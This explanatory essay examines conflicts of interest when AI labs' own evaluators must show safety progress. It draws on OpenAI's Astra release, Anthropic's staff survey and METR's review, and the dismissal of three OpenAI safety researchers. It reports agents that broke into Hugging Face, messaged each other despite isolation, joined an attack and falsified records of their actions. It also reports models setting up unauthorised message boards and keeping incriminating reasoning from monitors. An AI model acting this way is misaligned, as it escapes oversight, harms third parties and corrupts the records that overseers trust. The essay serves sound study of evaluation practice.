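# Conflicts of interest when a lab's evaluators must also demonstrate safety progress

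## The two jobs of a lab's safety evaluators

Companies that build the most capable AI models employ people to find out how dangerous those models are. Some of these internal evaluators test whether a model is capable of helping a beginner make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems on its own, or taking over the work of AI researchers. Others study how it behaves, such as whether it stays within its permissions. Red teams look for weaknesses by trying to get past a model's safeguards, such as its training to refuse harmful requests. Organisations outside the company, called third-party evaluators, also do some of this work. One is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews companies' claims about their safety.

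Executives rely on safety evaluation results when they decide whether to release a model. The company also shows these results to customers, governments and the public as proof that its models are getting safer. A serious fault is especially important for executives to know about, but it also weakens the company's claim of progress.

### From test result to release

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each publish a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Each framework contains capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company needs stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025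 version) has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

Every three to six months, Anthropic's in-house experts assess how much danger the company's models pose and set out their argument and evidence in a draft risk report. Colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, normally hear of the decision afterwards. Their approval is necessary only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with competitors' models.

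OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a panel of the company's own leaders. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, judges the remaining risk and recommends whether to release the model. Management can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that it had twice formally requested a delay, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over OpenAI's corporate structure.

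In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI gave a Preparedness team the job of evaluating, monitoring and forecasting risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team. OpenAI denied this, and a correction to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes OpenAI's reply that the research leaders for cyber, biological and self-improvement risks all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. On either account, the evaluators answer to an executive of the company whose models they test.

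OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 involved both uses. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after in-house tests over the previous few days, it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Roughly, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios noted in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the pause could delay any release. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and, in the same post, judged the new safeguards good enough for release.

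Two days later, OpenAI released the model and presented the test results as evidence of improvement. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to trick into harmful answers than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged about half as often as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. *Path to Astra* had already reported a refusal rate of 91.5% on a set of cyber-misuse tests, compared with 59% for Sol. However, Astra was also harder to monitor, because it was better at keeping incriminating material out of the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read.

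In under four weeks, OpenAI's own testing delayed a product, cleared it and supplied the claims of progress made at its launch. The August alarm is good evidence that in-house evaluators can report bad news about a flagship model and see executives act on it. One case isn't enough to tell how often such news fails to reach them.

Regulators are another audience. OpenAI (2026) published a document in May that sets out how its safety practices match legal requirements in California and the European Union. Sometimes the target is the evaluators' own performance. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of dated public goals, Anthropic aims by January 2027 to have an in-house red-teaming method that outperforms the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding ways past the safeguards. The wording of such a goal matters, because a team that must find more faults than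 the bounty hunters has a reason to look hard, while one whose company wants fewer flags than last time has a reason, however slight, to look less hard.

### Conflict of interest and fraud

A conflict of interest exists when a second interest, such as pay, career or a release date, could sway a judgement that should serve a first one, such as finding dangers. This follows the definition in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which an expert committee wrote for American medicine in 2009. The conflict is a risk, so it exists whether or not it has swayed anybody. The second interest is usually respectable, and wanting a promotion or a successful product is fine as long as the wish doesn't outweigh the duty. The committee also cites research suggesting that small gifts can shift decisions and that people may not notice the influence on themselves.

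Fraud differs from a conflict of interest because it requires an intent to deceive. An evaluator who deletes a failed test from the records commits fraud. But an evaluator who is slightly quicker to treat a borderline score as noise because the launch is on Thursday may believe everything in the resulting report. Professional codes also distinguish the two. As the National Academies point out, the American Bar Association's Model Rules define fraud but only describe the situations that lawyers call conflicts of interest.

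People with a conflict of interest often ask others to judge their record instead of their circumstances. The committee answers that outsiders can rarely establish a person's motives, and that a serious attempt would be intrusive and slow. Judging the work itself is not much more reliable, because most people affected by a decision lack the expertise, and experts may reach their conclusions only after the harm is done. Both points apply with some force to AI, where a reader of a launch announcement cannot rerun the tests.

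Evidence of safety progress is a second interest, separate from the evaluators' purpose, because a company wants that evidence whether or not the progress is real. Progress itself is not a second interest, since the evaluators are there to help make models safer.

### Where bias can enter

Between planning a test and publishing the report, evaluators and their managers make at least six choices that a second interest can influence.

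1. What to test. Anthropic's clearest tests have saturated, meaning that they no longer register gains in ability, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*; somebody has to choose the replacements, and some candidates will look less alarming than others.
2. How much effort to spend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. Anthropic (2026), in its log of policy changes, has an admission from 2024 that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step.
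3. When to stop. In the same round Anthropic finished three days late in order to improve its elicitation; a team under more pressure could have stopped on the day, with a lower score.
4. How to read an unclear result. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out its AI-research threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like", and one such judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records.
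5. What to write up. OpenAI made Astra's poorer monitorability one of seven main points at launch, when it could have left the finding to the long technical document behind the announcement.
6. What to publish. Anthropic redacts its public risk reports and discloses that each redaction exists, while at least 200 employees see the full text.

None of these examples proves bias. Anthropic judged the risk from its missing techniques to be low, and both companies disclosed the awkward facts themselves. But each choice requires discretion, and a slight bias in how evaluators use it would leave no evidence.

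The effect of a conflict of interest is also hard to distinguish from a plain mistake. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had no monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Perhaps anyone would have made the same estimate, but a low estimate also let OpenAI avoid the cost of monitoring. The monitoring it has since made mandatory for its most capable training runs adds about 20% to their computing costs.

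Management also decides, before any test begins, where the threshold lies. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to be AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and is now AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's models may give such groups significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic said it made the change to more closely track the danger it worries about. That may well be so, but a reader who sees only "threshold not met" would still want to know that the threshold had changed.

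### What a clean report is worth

Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of a serious problem, and an evaluator who never raises false alarms then publishes a clean report. How worried should a reader still be?

It depends on how often the evaluator reports a problem that exists. Call that rate *r*. The chance of a problem after a clean report is

0.2 × (1 − *r*) / [0.2 × (1 − *r*) + 0.8].

If 200 of 1,000 such models have a serious problem, an evaluator with a reporting rate of 90% misses or passes over 20 of them and gives clean reports to those 20 and to the 800 sound models. About 2.4% of the models with clean reports (20 of 820) then have a serious problem. At a reporting rate of 50%, the share is about 11% (100 of 900). If the evaluator never reports anything, it is 20%, the same as before the evaluation. All three evaluators publish the same clean report, so a reader who does not know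 the reporting rate cannot tell how much the report lowers the chance of a serious problem.

(The assumption about false alarms does little work here. If the evaluator wrongly flags a tenth of the sound models, the two figures become 2.7% and 12.2%.)

The rate covers both finding a problem and passing it on, so several small biases can lower it as much as one large bias, even if nobody behaves badly. Suppose a problem has a 90% chance of surviving each of the six choices above, independently. It then reaches the reader only 53% of the time, and the risk remaining after a clean report is about 10.5%.

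If false alarms never happen, an alarm is conclusive even when the reporting rate is low, which is why OpenAI's August announcement was easy to believe. (A company might gain something by advertising how powerful its model is, but delaying a flagship model is an expensive way to do it.) Good news is harder to interpret. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called Anthropic's August 2026 report a moderately positive update "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", a presumption that amounts to a guess at the reporting rate, *r*.

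### The case for insiders

Labs still have good reasons to employ evaluators in-house. In-house evaluators can test unreleased models, and versions without the safeguards that customers encounter, whereas most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). They also know how their colleagues trained a model and where its weak spots are likely to be. They are quick as well. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra one night in August, after a few days of results, and announced it the next day. And an evaluator who took the job out of fear of what AI might do has a personal motive to find faults, which a contract cannot provide.

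Insiders can also get things fixed. In July 2026, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described what happened when some of its staff began using a model built for long tasks. They met new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. An outsider with a week's access to the finished product would have had little chance of seeing those failures, let alone of changing the tests. (The in-house tests had missed them too, of course.)

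An insider who finds 95% of problems and reports 60% of those reports 57% of all problems. An outsider who finds half and reports every one reports 50%, so a clean report from the insider is slightly stronger evidence of safety. Independence helps only if it doesn't reduce evaluators' access and skill too much.

### Four remedies

Other fields with the same difficulty have tried four main remedies. Rotation means replacing a company's or product's evaluator after a fixed time. Blinding means keeping people in a study from knowing facts that could bias them, such as which result favours the sponsor. Pre-registration means recording a study's questions, measures and planned analysis before anyone knows its results. External verification means having someone independent of the company check its claims.

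Advocates of external verification want outside evaluators to have both access and independence. Brundage and colleagues, who warn against companies "checking their own homework", ask for deep and secure access to non-public information. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, add that evaluators must be free to choose their methods, interpret the results and communicate them without undue influence from the developer. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, describe the general idea as "trust but verify". An outside evaluator can also have a conflict of interest, most plainly under issuer-pays, the credit-rating arrangement in which the party being assessed chooses and pays the assessor.

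## Anthropic's staff survey and METR's review of it

Anthropic surveyed 16 staff to judge whether a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do a junior AI researcher's job. METR later reviewed the survey with access to unpublished material, including the questions. As a result, outsiders can trace nearly every step from the mixed answers to a confident sentence in a risk report.

### Why Anthropic asked its staff

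The capability threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for Anthropic. (The threshold in Anthropic's current policy is higher.) Anthropic used automated tests to show that a model was still well short of this level, but by February they were nearly useless for that purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document of test results that accompanied Opus 4.6, reports that the model had saturated most of them.

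In one test, Opus 4.6 had to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to speed it up 300-fold. The model managed 190-fold with the usual scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work) and 427-fold with an experimental one. On another group of tests, which Anthropic had adapted from its own research projects, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the model having reached the threshold, and it scored 0.612. It still failed a few tasks, such as the hardest version of a forecasting problem, but Anthropic no longer thought the tests could settle whether it had reached the threshold.

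Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether, with better scaffolding and tools, the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher in their area within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible.

Anthropic then contacted all five people who had not said "unlikely", because several of them had given other answers that fit poorly with a yes. For example, some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or reported that it barely sped up their own work. According to Anthropic, each of the five had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection.

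The system card includes both the original split and the follow-up. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also dated February, rated the risk from automated research as "very low". Its section on that risk summarized the survey in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

This was not accurate. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives a more accurate count, in which fifteen participants put the chance below 50%, four of them only after the follow-up, and one gave no direct answer. The error was small but favoured Anthropic's conclusion.

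### What METR criticised

METR published its review in May 2026 in two versions. The original covers the risk report as it stood in late April, and the updated one allows for corrections Anthropic was planning. METR (2026) recommends the original, which lists nine issues. METR rated four of them minor and five significant, meaning that those five cast real doubt on a claim without overturning the risk report's conclusion.

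Seven of the nine concern the survey. The table matches each with one of the six choices from the previous section.

| METR's criticism | Choice at which bias could enter | METR's rating |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", meaning under 50% | What to test | Significant |
| The title and wording may have nudged staff towards a no | What to test | Minor |
| Staff may be poor judges of AI's effect on their work, especially of the most that an unfamiliar model could do | How much effort to spend on elicitation | Significant |
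| Only 16 people answered | When to stop | Minor |
| Anthropic went back only to people whose answers implied more risk | When to stop | Minor |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | How to read an unclear result | Significant |
| Anthropic left out the word "modest" when it described the scaffolding | What to write up | Minor |

The first criticism is probably the most damaging. If all 16 people had put the chance at 45%, the result would have looked the same as if all 16 had put it at 1%. Anthropic wanted to support a claim of very low risk, but these answers could not distinguish very low risk from a chance of nearly 50%. METR suggested adding a "very unlikely" option for chances under 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

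The survey's title named ASL-4, the next of Anthropic's safety levels, and its opening told staff that their answers would be a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. METR didn't think stating this purpose was improper, and the phrase mentions both outcomes. The label above the most important question was more leading. It referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, so anyone who did expect to see them had to start by disagreeing with the survey's stated expectation.

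The omission of the word "modest" from the risk report matters more than its rating suggests, because readers would think the staff had ruled out more than they had. Staff had answered a question about modest improvements to the scaffolding. Anthropic reported in the system card that some of them thought Opus 4.6 would already meet the threshold with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. The experimental scaffold had also more than doubled the model's best result on the coding test.

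Even if one in ten of Anthropic's technical staff would have said yes and kept to that answer, a random group of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time (0.9 to the power of 16). Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of the models, but this time Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles. It argued that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but admitted that people with little experience of a model find it hard to judge. Either sample would be defensible, so the choice also left room for bias.

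The other two issues concern the argument as a whole. METR wanted an explicit case for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research enormously without fully automating it, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

### Bias or haste

Five of the seven flaws in the survey made the risk look lower than the answers justified: the coarse options, the wording, the follow-up, the missing answer and the missing word. The other two had no obvious direction. If each of the five had been an honest mistake, equally likely to make the risk look higher or lower, all five would have made it look lower only about 3% of the time. But METR was looking for reasons the risk might be higher than Anthropic claimed, so it was less likely to list mistakes in the other direction. The pattern is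 therefore weak evidence of a bias toward reassurance.

METR also gave its lower rating to the two flaws that look most like bias, the wording and the selective follow-up. Coarse options and poor judgement among respondents would spoil a survey run by people with nothing at stake. Haste might explain a lot as well. Anthropic acknowledged that its staff had worked under time pressure in this round and had used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the software that tested it. (If the pressure came from the release date, though, haste and the conflict of interest are not really separate explanations.)

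Anthropic had also not decided in advance what survey result would rule the threshold out, although in the same round it pre-registered what result would count in a trial of whether the model helped biologists design novel experiments. For the survey, it expected only broadly that a model over the threshold would get "many affirmative responses" across most or all parts of the company. Five of 16 might well have fallen short of that, so Anthropic could have published the original split in its risk report and argued that the threshold was still some way off. After the follow-up, the result was a unanimous no.

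### How one-sided follow-up lowers the count

It is good practice to follow up with respondents who seem to have misunderstood a question. But following up only with those who answered yes can bias the result, because the number of yes answers can then only fall.

Suppose that half of the people who say yes would change their minds in a second conversation. Anthropic starts with five, so on average 2.5 remain out of 16. Now suppose it also asks the other eleven again, and that 10% of them change to yes. That adds 1.1, and the expected count is 3.6. In general, if a share *d* of the yes answers turn into no and a share *u* of the no answers turn into yes, the expected count is

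5 × (1 − *d*) + 11 × *u*.

Asking only the five fixes *u* at zero, whatever the other eleven would have said. In this example, that leaves almost a third fewer yes answers than a second conversation with everybody would have left.

These rates are invented, and in the real case none of the five answers remained a yes. The claim that no participant thought the threshold was met is especially sensitive to what was left out, because just one of the eleven changing to yes would have made it false. If each had a 10% chance of changing to yes, the chance that at least one would is 69%, and even with a 2% chance each, it is 20%.

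How likely such changes were depends on why the five revised their answers. Some had been thinking of an easier threshold than the real one, so a few of the eleven may have been thinking of a harder one, perhaps a model that could replace a senior colleague. Their answer of "unlikely" would then have been just as mistaken. Others became more pessimistic when they thought again, and it would be surprising if reflection never made anyone more optimistic. The eleven could also have given odd combinations of answers, since estimates of how much the model raised people's productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Anthropic describes no check on them, though it would have taken only eleven more messages.

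METR also thought that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. An employee who ticks "likely" and then hears from a colleague about it can easily guess that the answer was surprising.

### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed the five original answers in the system card, before METR began its review, and explained why it had contacted the people who gave them. Without that disclosure, METR might never have known to ask about them. In the same document, Anthropic called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and predicted that near-future models would probably cross it. A company trying to hide its doubts would not have written that. Anthropic also told METR about the missing answer.

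METR saw no sign that the follow-up had strongly pressured anyone, although it received only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic's explanation is also plausible on its face, because someone who thinks a model can replace a junior researcher but can't handle a week-long task has probably misread one of the two questions.

The second interest was also weaker than it first appears. Under the rules at the time, a model that crossed the threshold needed a certain standard of security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Opus 4.6 already met the security standard, and Anthropic chose to write the case anyway because it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold. A survey result showing that it had would have been awkward for Anthropic, but would have required little beyond what the company was already doing.

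METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It also relied on unpublished information from Anthropic, such as examples of the model's mistakes, on its own tests, and on the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

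Those months of public use could not have informed the decision to release the model. In February Anthropic had the survey, its staff's comments on the model's weaknesses, and a record of real tasks that the model had failed but a junior researcher would have found straightforward. This evidence pointed to the right answer. But an evaluator who answered "very low" for every model would also have been right so far, so this success is little evidence of the survey's reporting rate, its chance of catching a model that *had* crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), completed in March, METR had already doubted that so small a survey would reliably catch worrying new abilities.

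Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic "went forward anyway based on a survey of Anthropic employees", but he added that every other company's system was worse.

### The power to block the review

METR saw the unpublished material under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked the review before publication. This editorial control was mainly for removing sensitive information, and METR was free to say whether Anthropic had removed any. Anthropic redacted nothing from the May review.

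It could, however, have vetoed the review altogether. METR explained the veto as part of a pilot arrangement and hopes to limit such checks to redactions in future. (In METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, a later project inside several AI companies, the companies approved the release of confidential facts but "had no editorial control", METR wrote.)

A veto can bias what the public reads even if a company never uses it, because reviewers may soften a draft to get it approved. If a company does use it, readers see only the reviews it allowed. The danger was smaller here because Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so a veto would have been conspicuous. METR's published verdict was also that the evidence was inadequate, which is an unlikely conclusion from a reviewer who had given in to pressure. A company that expected a much worse verdict could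 still have decided that blocking the review would hurt it less than publication.

METR gave Anthropic time to respond, sending it a list of disagreements on 25 March and a full draft on 14 April. Sharing criticisms early helps catch errors and improves the final risk report, but it can also make the original work look better than it was. METR published both versions of its review, which let readers see which criticisms had been removed and why.

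### Three reviews in eight months

METR had by then reviewed two other Anthropic reports, both on sabotage, which here means harmful actions a model takes on its own that make a later catastrophe more likely. In its October 2025 *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR agreed that the risk was very low and found the report's own evidence good enough to support that conclusion. It agreed again in March 2026 when it reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, but it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without major incidents. By May, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had not had outside evidence.

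The May review dealt with a different risk, so this is not a clean trend, but one reason for the change is fairly clear. In 2025 Anthropic could argue that Opus 4 would have trouble carrying out a complicated plot because it often made obvious errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. As models improved, Anthropic could no longer rely on this kind of evidence, and a staff survey was a weak replacement. In March METR still thought it feasible to build tests that would establish an upper limit on what current models could do, and recommended that Anthropic build them.

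During the October review, METR's questions also led Anthropic to reconsider one of its findings. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was about whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that this might not be true and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had completed only one interview by the time it published.

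The March review shows how a reviewer can miss an error in a lab's count. METR objected that the claim of "0 of 16" somewhat overstated the survey's result, and it raised the possibility of pressure during the follow-up. But after putting more than two dozen questions to Anthropic, it still believed that all five people had changed their answers to no, which is how the system card reads. The missing answer came to light only in the next review, and METR could correct the count only after Anthropic told it that the count was wrong.

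Anthropic did not act on every criticism. Its changes between the February and March versions of the sabotage report led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones, but METR's review of the second version still objected to "0 of 16". The total had fallen by more during the October review, from 23 issues to 12, but METR published only the final version, so readers cannot compare the two lists.

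Publication of the earlier reviews went much like that of the May review. METR understood that Anthropic would check the October review for leaks, not approve its conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes. For the March review, Anthropic had the same veto as in May, and METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's.

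### What changed afterwards

METR expected Anthropic to correct the February risk report by acknowledging the missing answer and restoring the word "modest". For future surveys, it asked for a larger sample, finer answer options, neutral wording and a description of how long each participant had used the model. It also recommended measures that do not depend on opinion, such as how quickly AI training is becoming more efficient.

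Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, asked a different question. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic now looked for "a doubling of the pace of progress" compared with the time before AI sped up its research. Anthropic judged that this had not happened, but was "less confident in this assessment" than before. A separate internal poll, described in The State of AI, covered 130 research staff, about eight times as many as the February survey. The larger sample makes chance less of a problem but does not remove the other problems, since the respondents still work for the company whose model they are judging.

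Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a risk report. Mowshowitz noted that it had not requested one for the August report and urged it to do so next time.

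## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

METR learned of the missing answer in Anthropic's survey only because Anthropic told it. Outside evaluators need a lot of such help from a company's employees, who know which records exist, how a test worked and which results looked odd. But employees who help may expose faults in a product their salaries depend on. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including its technical contact for METR. OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about whether work with outside evaluators played any part in the dismissals.

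### The investigation before the dismissals

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Their 91-page analysis came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

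METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In about 7% of the records the investigators examined, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked for about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were. Brundage and colleagues had warned in January that developers can substantially influence the timing,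 scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, and OpenAI had a say in all three here.

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI and ended up spending six, because the company invited them back twice to fill gaps in their data. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or put questions to the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR noted that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much broader one, for a total of about 1,300. Many were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents, which METR called "often-unreliable". (They ran much of this analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident.)

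METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the investigation, and its comments led to changes in the report's emphasis and tone. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it.

OpenAI had paid METR no fee, but METR acknowledged in a footnote that it had a conflict of interest of its own. It relies on good relationships with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators after the next serious incident. METR said these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting and redaction, although it stood by its claims and conclusions.

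Nine OpenAI researchers spoke to the investigators in some depth. Several mentioned that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The agreed questions didn't cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, so METR had no mandate to look into it. OpenAI had already described some of this behaviour at a security conference, so the researchers weren't revealing a secret. But outside evaluators can learn about problems they never thought to ask about from conversations like these, only if employees feel free to talk.

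### Two accounts of the dismissals

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would expand outside evaluators' access. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, with Korbak as METR's technical contact. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

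OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" found that the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also said that each had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

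The three researchers said they were given different reasons. Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. He said the only reason he heard, never in writing, was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and the IT department had not acted on her request to remove that access.

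In a letter published on 8 October, they also denied leaking to The Information, a news site, concerns about monitoring Astra. The site had written about the subject on 1 September. They argued that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past", and urged OpenAI to keep its promises about outside evaluators and about being able to monitor its models. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations. It told staff in an internal memo, which it shared with NPR, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

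### What remains unknown

OpenAI has not published the investigation's findings or said which rule each person broke, so outsiders can't tell whether Korbak sent METR something he had no permission to send, whether Balesni's precautions were adequate, or whether Wang's explanation is complete. Companies often have good reasons to keep personnel matters private. The three researchers also have reputations to protect, which gives them an interest in how the events are described.

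Two of the three had worked on the same investigation involving METR. That is roughly what one would expect if OpenAI wanted to punish people for being too helpful, but also if its account is right. People who deal with outside evaluators handle more confidential material than most, so they have more opportunities to mishandle it. OpenAI said the violations went *beyond* work with an outside group, which might mean that some of them happened during that work, but Forlini reports that the company did not link the dismissals to communication with METR.

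Both accounts could also be partly true. A company can discover a real breach and punish it more severely because the employee has been a nuisance. Ruling that out would require knowing how OpenAI treated other people who broke the same rules, and neither side has provided that information.

In the letter, the three researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR. That has not happened so far. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR among the first outside assessors.

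### Why the dismissals can silence people either way

Two of the three dismissed safety researchers say they lost their jobs for talking to outsiders, while OpenAI blames the handling of information. Even if OpenAI is entirely right, its remaining employees can't tell which conversations are safe unless the company has told them exactly what the three did. Without that information, the easiest response is to have fewer conversations with outsiders.

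If the three researchers are right, the colleague has the same reason to keep quiet, and a stronger one as well. The effect depends on which account the remaining staff believe, and they may believe the wrong one. It also depends on how clear the rules are. A company that dismissed someone for a real breach and explained to staff what the rules prohibited could do little to discourage others from talking.

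Even a moderate loss of candour can matter. In an invented example, suppose three employees know about a serious problem, each has a 50% chance of mentioning it to an outside evaluator, and the evaluator has no other way of finding out. The evaluator then hears about it 87.5% of the time. If each employee's chance drops to 30%, this falls to about 66%, even though the evaluator does the same work. Under the earlier assumptions of a 20% chance of a serious problem and no false alarms, the risk that remains after a clean report rises from 3% to nearly 8%.

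There is little direct evidence of how large the effect was at OpenAI. The letter's claim that current employees were afraid to speak comes from people who had just left in anger, and METR declined to comment on the dismissals. The memo may have reassured some staff, but others may have remembered Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 for an alleged leak. As Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said the leak was a safety planning document he had shared with outside researchers for comment, after removing a sensitive detail. OpenAI said it did not dismiss him because of the concerns he had raised.

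Strict confidentiality rules can also help outside evaluators. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from the models' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty of them, citing intellectual property. A company that could not trust its staff or outside evaluators with such material would probably show evaluators much less of it. But vague confidentiality rules also give managers a respectable reason to dismiss almost anyone who often talks to outsiders.

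### Pay and shares

AI companies pay their staff, usually including the people who test the models, partly in shares or similar stakes. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish how much their evaluators hold, or whether anyone's bonus depends on a release date. Shares give an evaluator a reason to want a launch to go well, but they can also encourage caution, because a disaster after the launch would hurt the share price more than a delay would.

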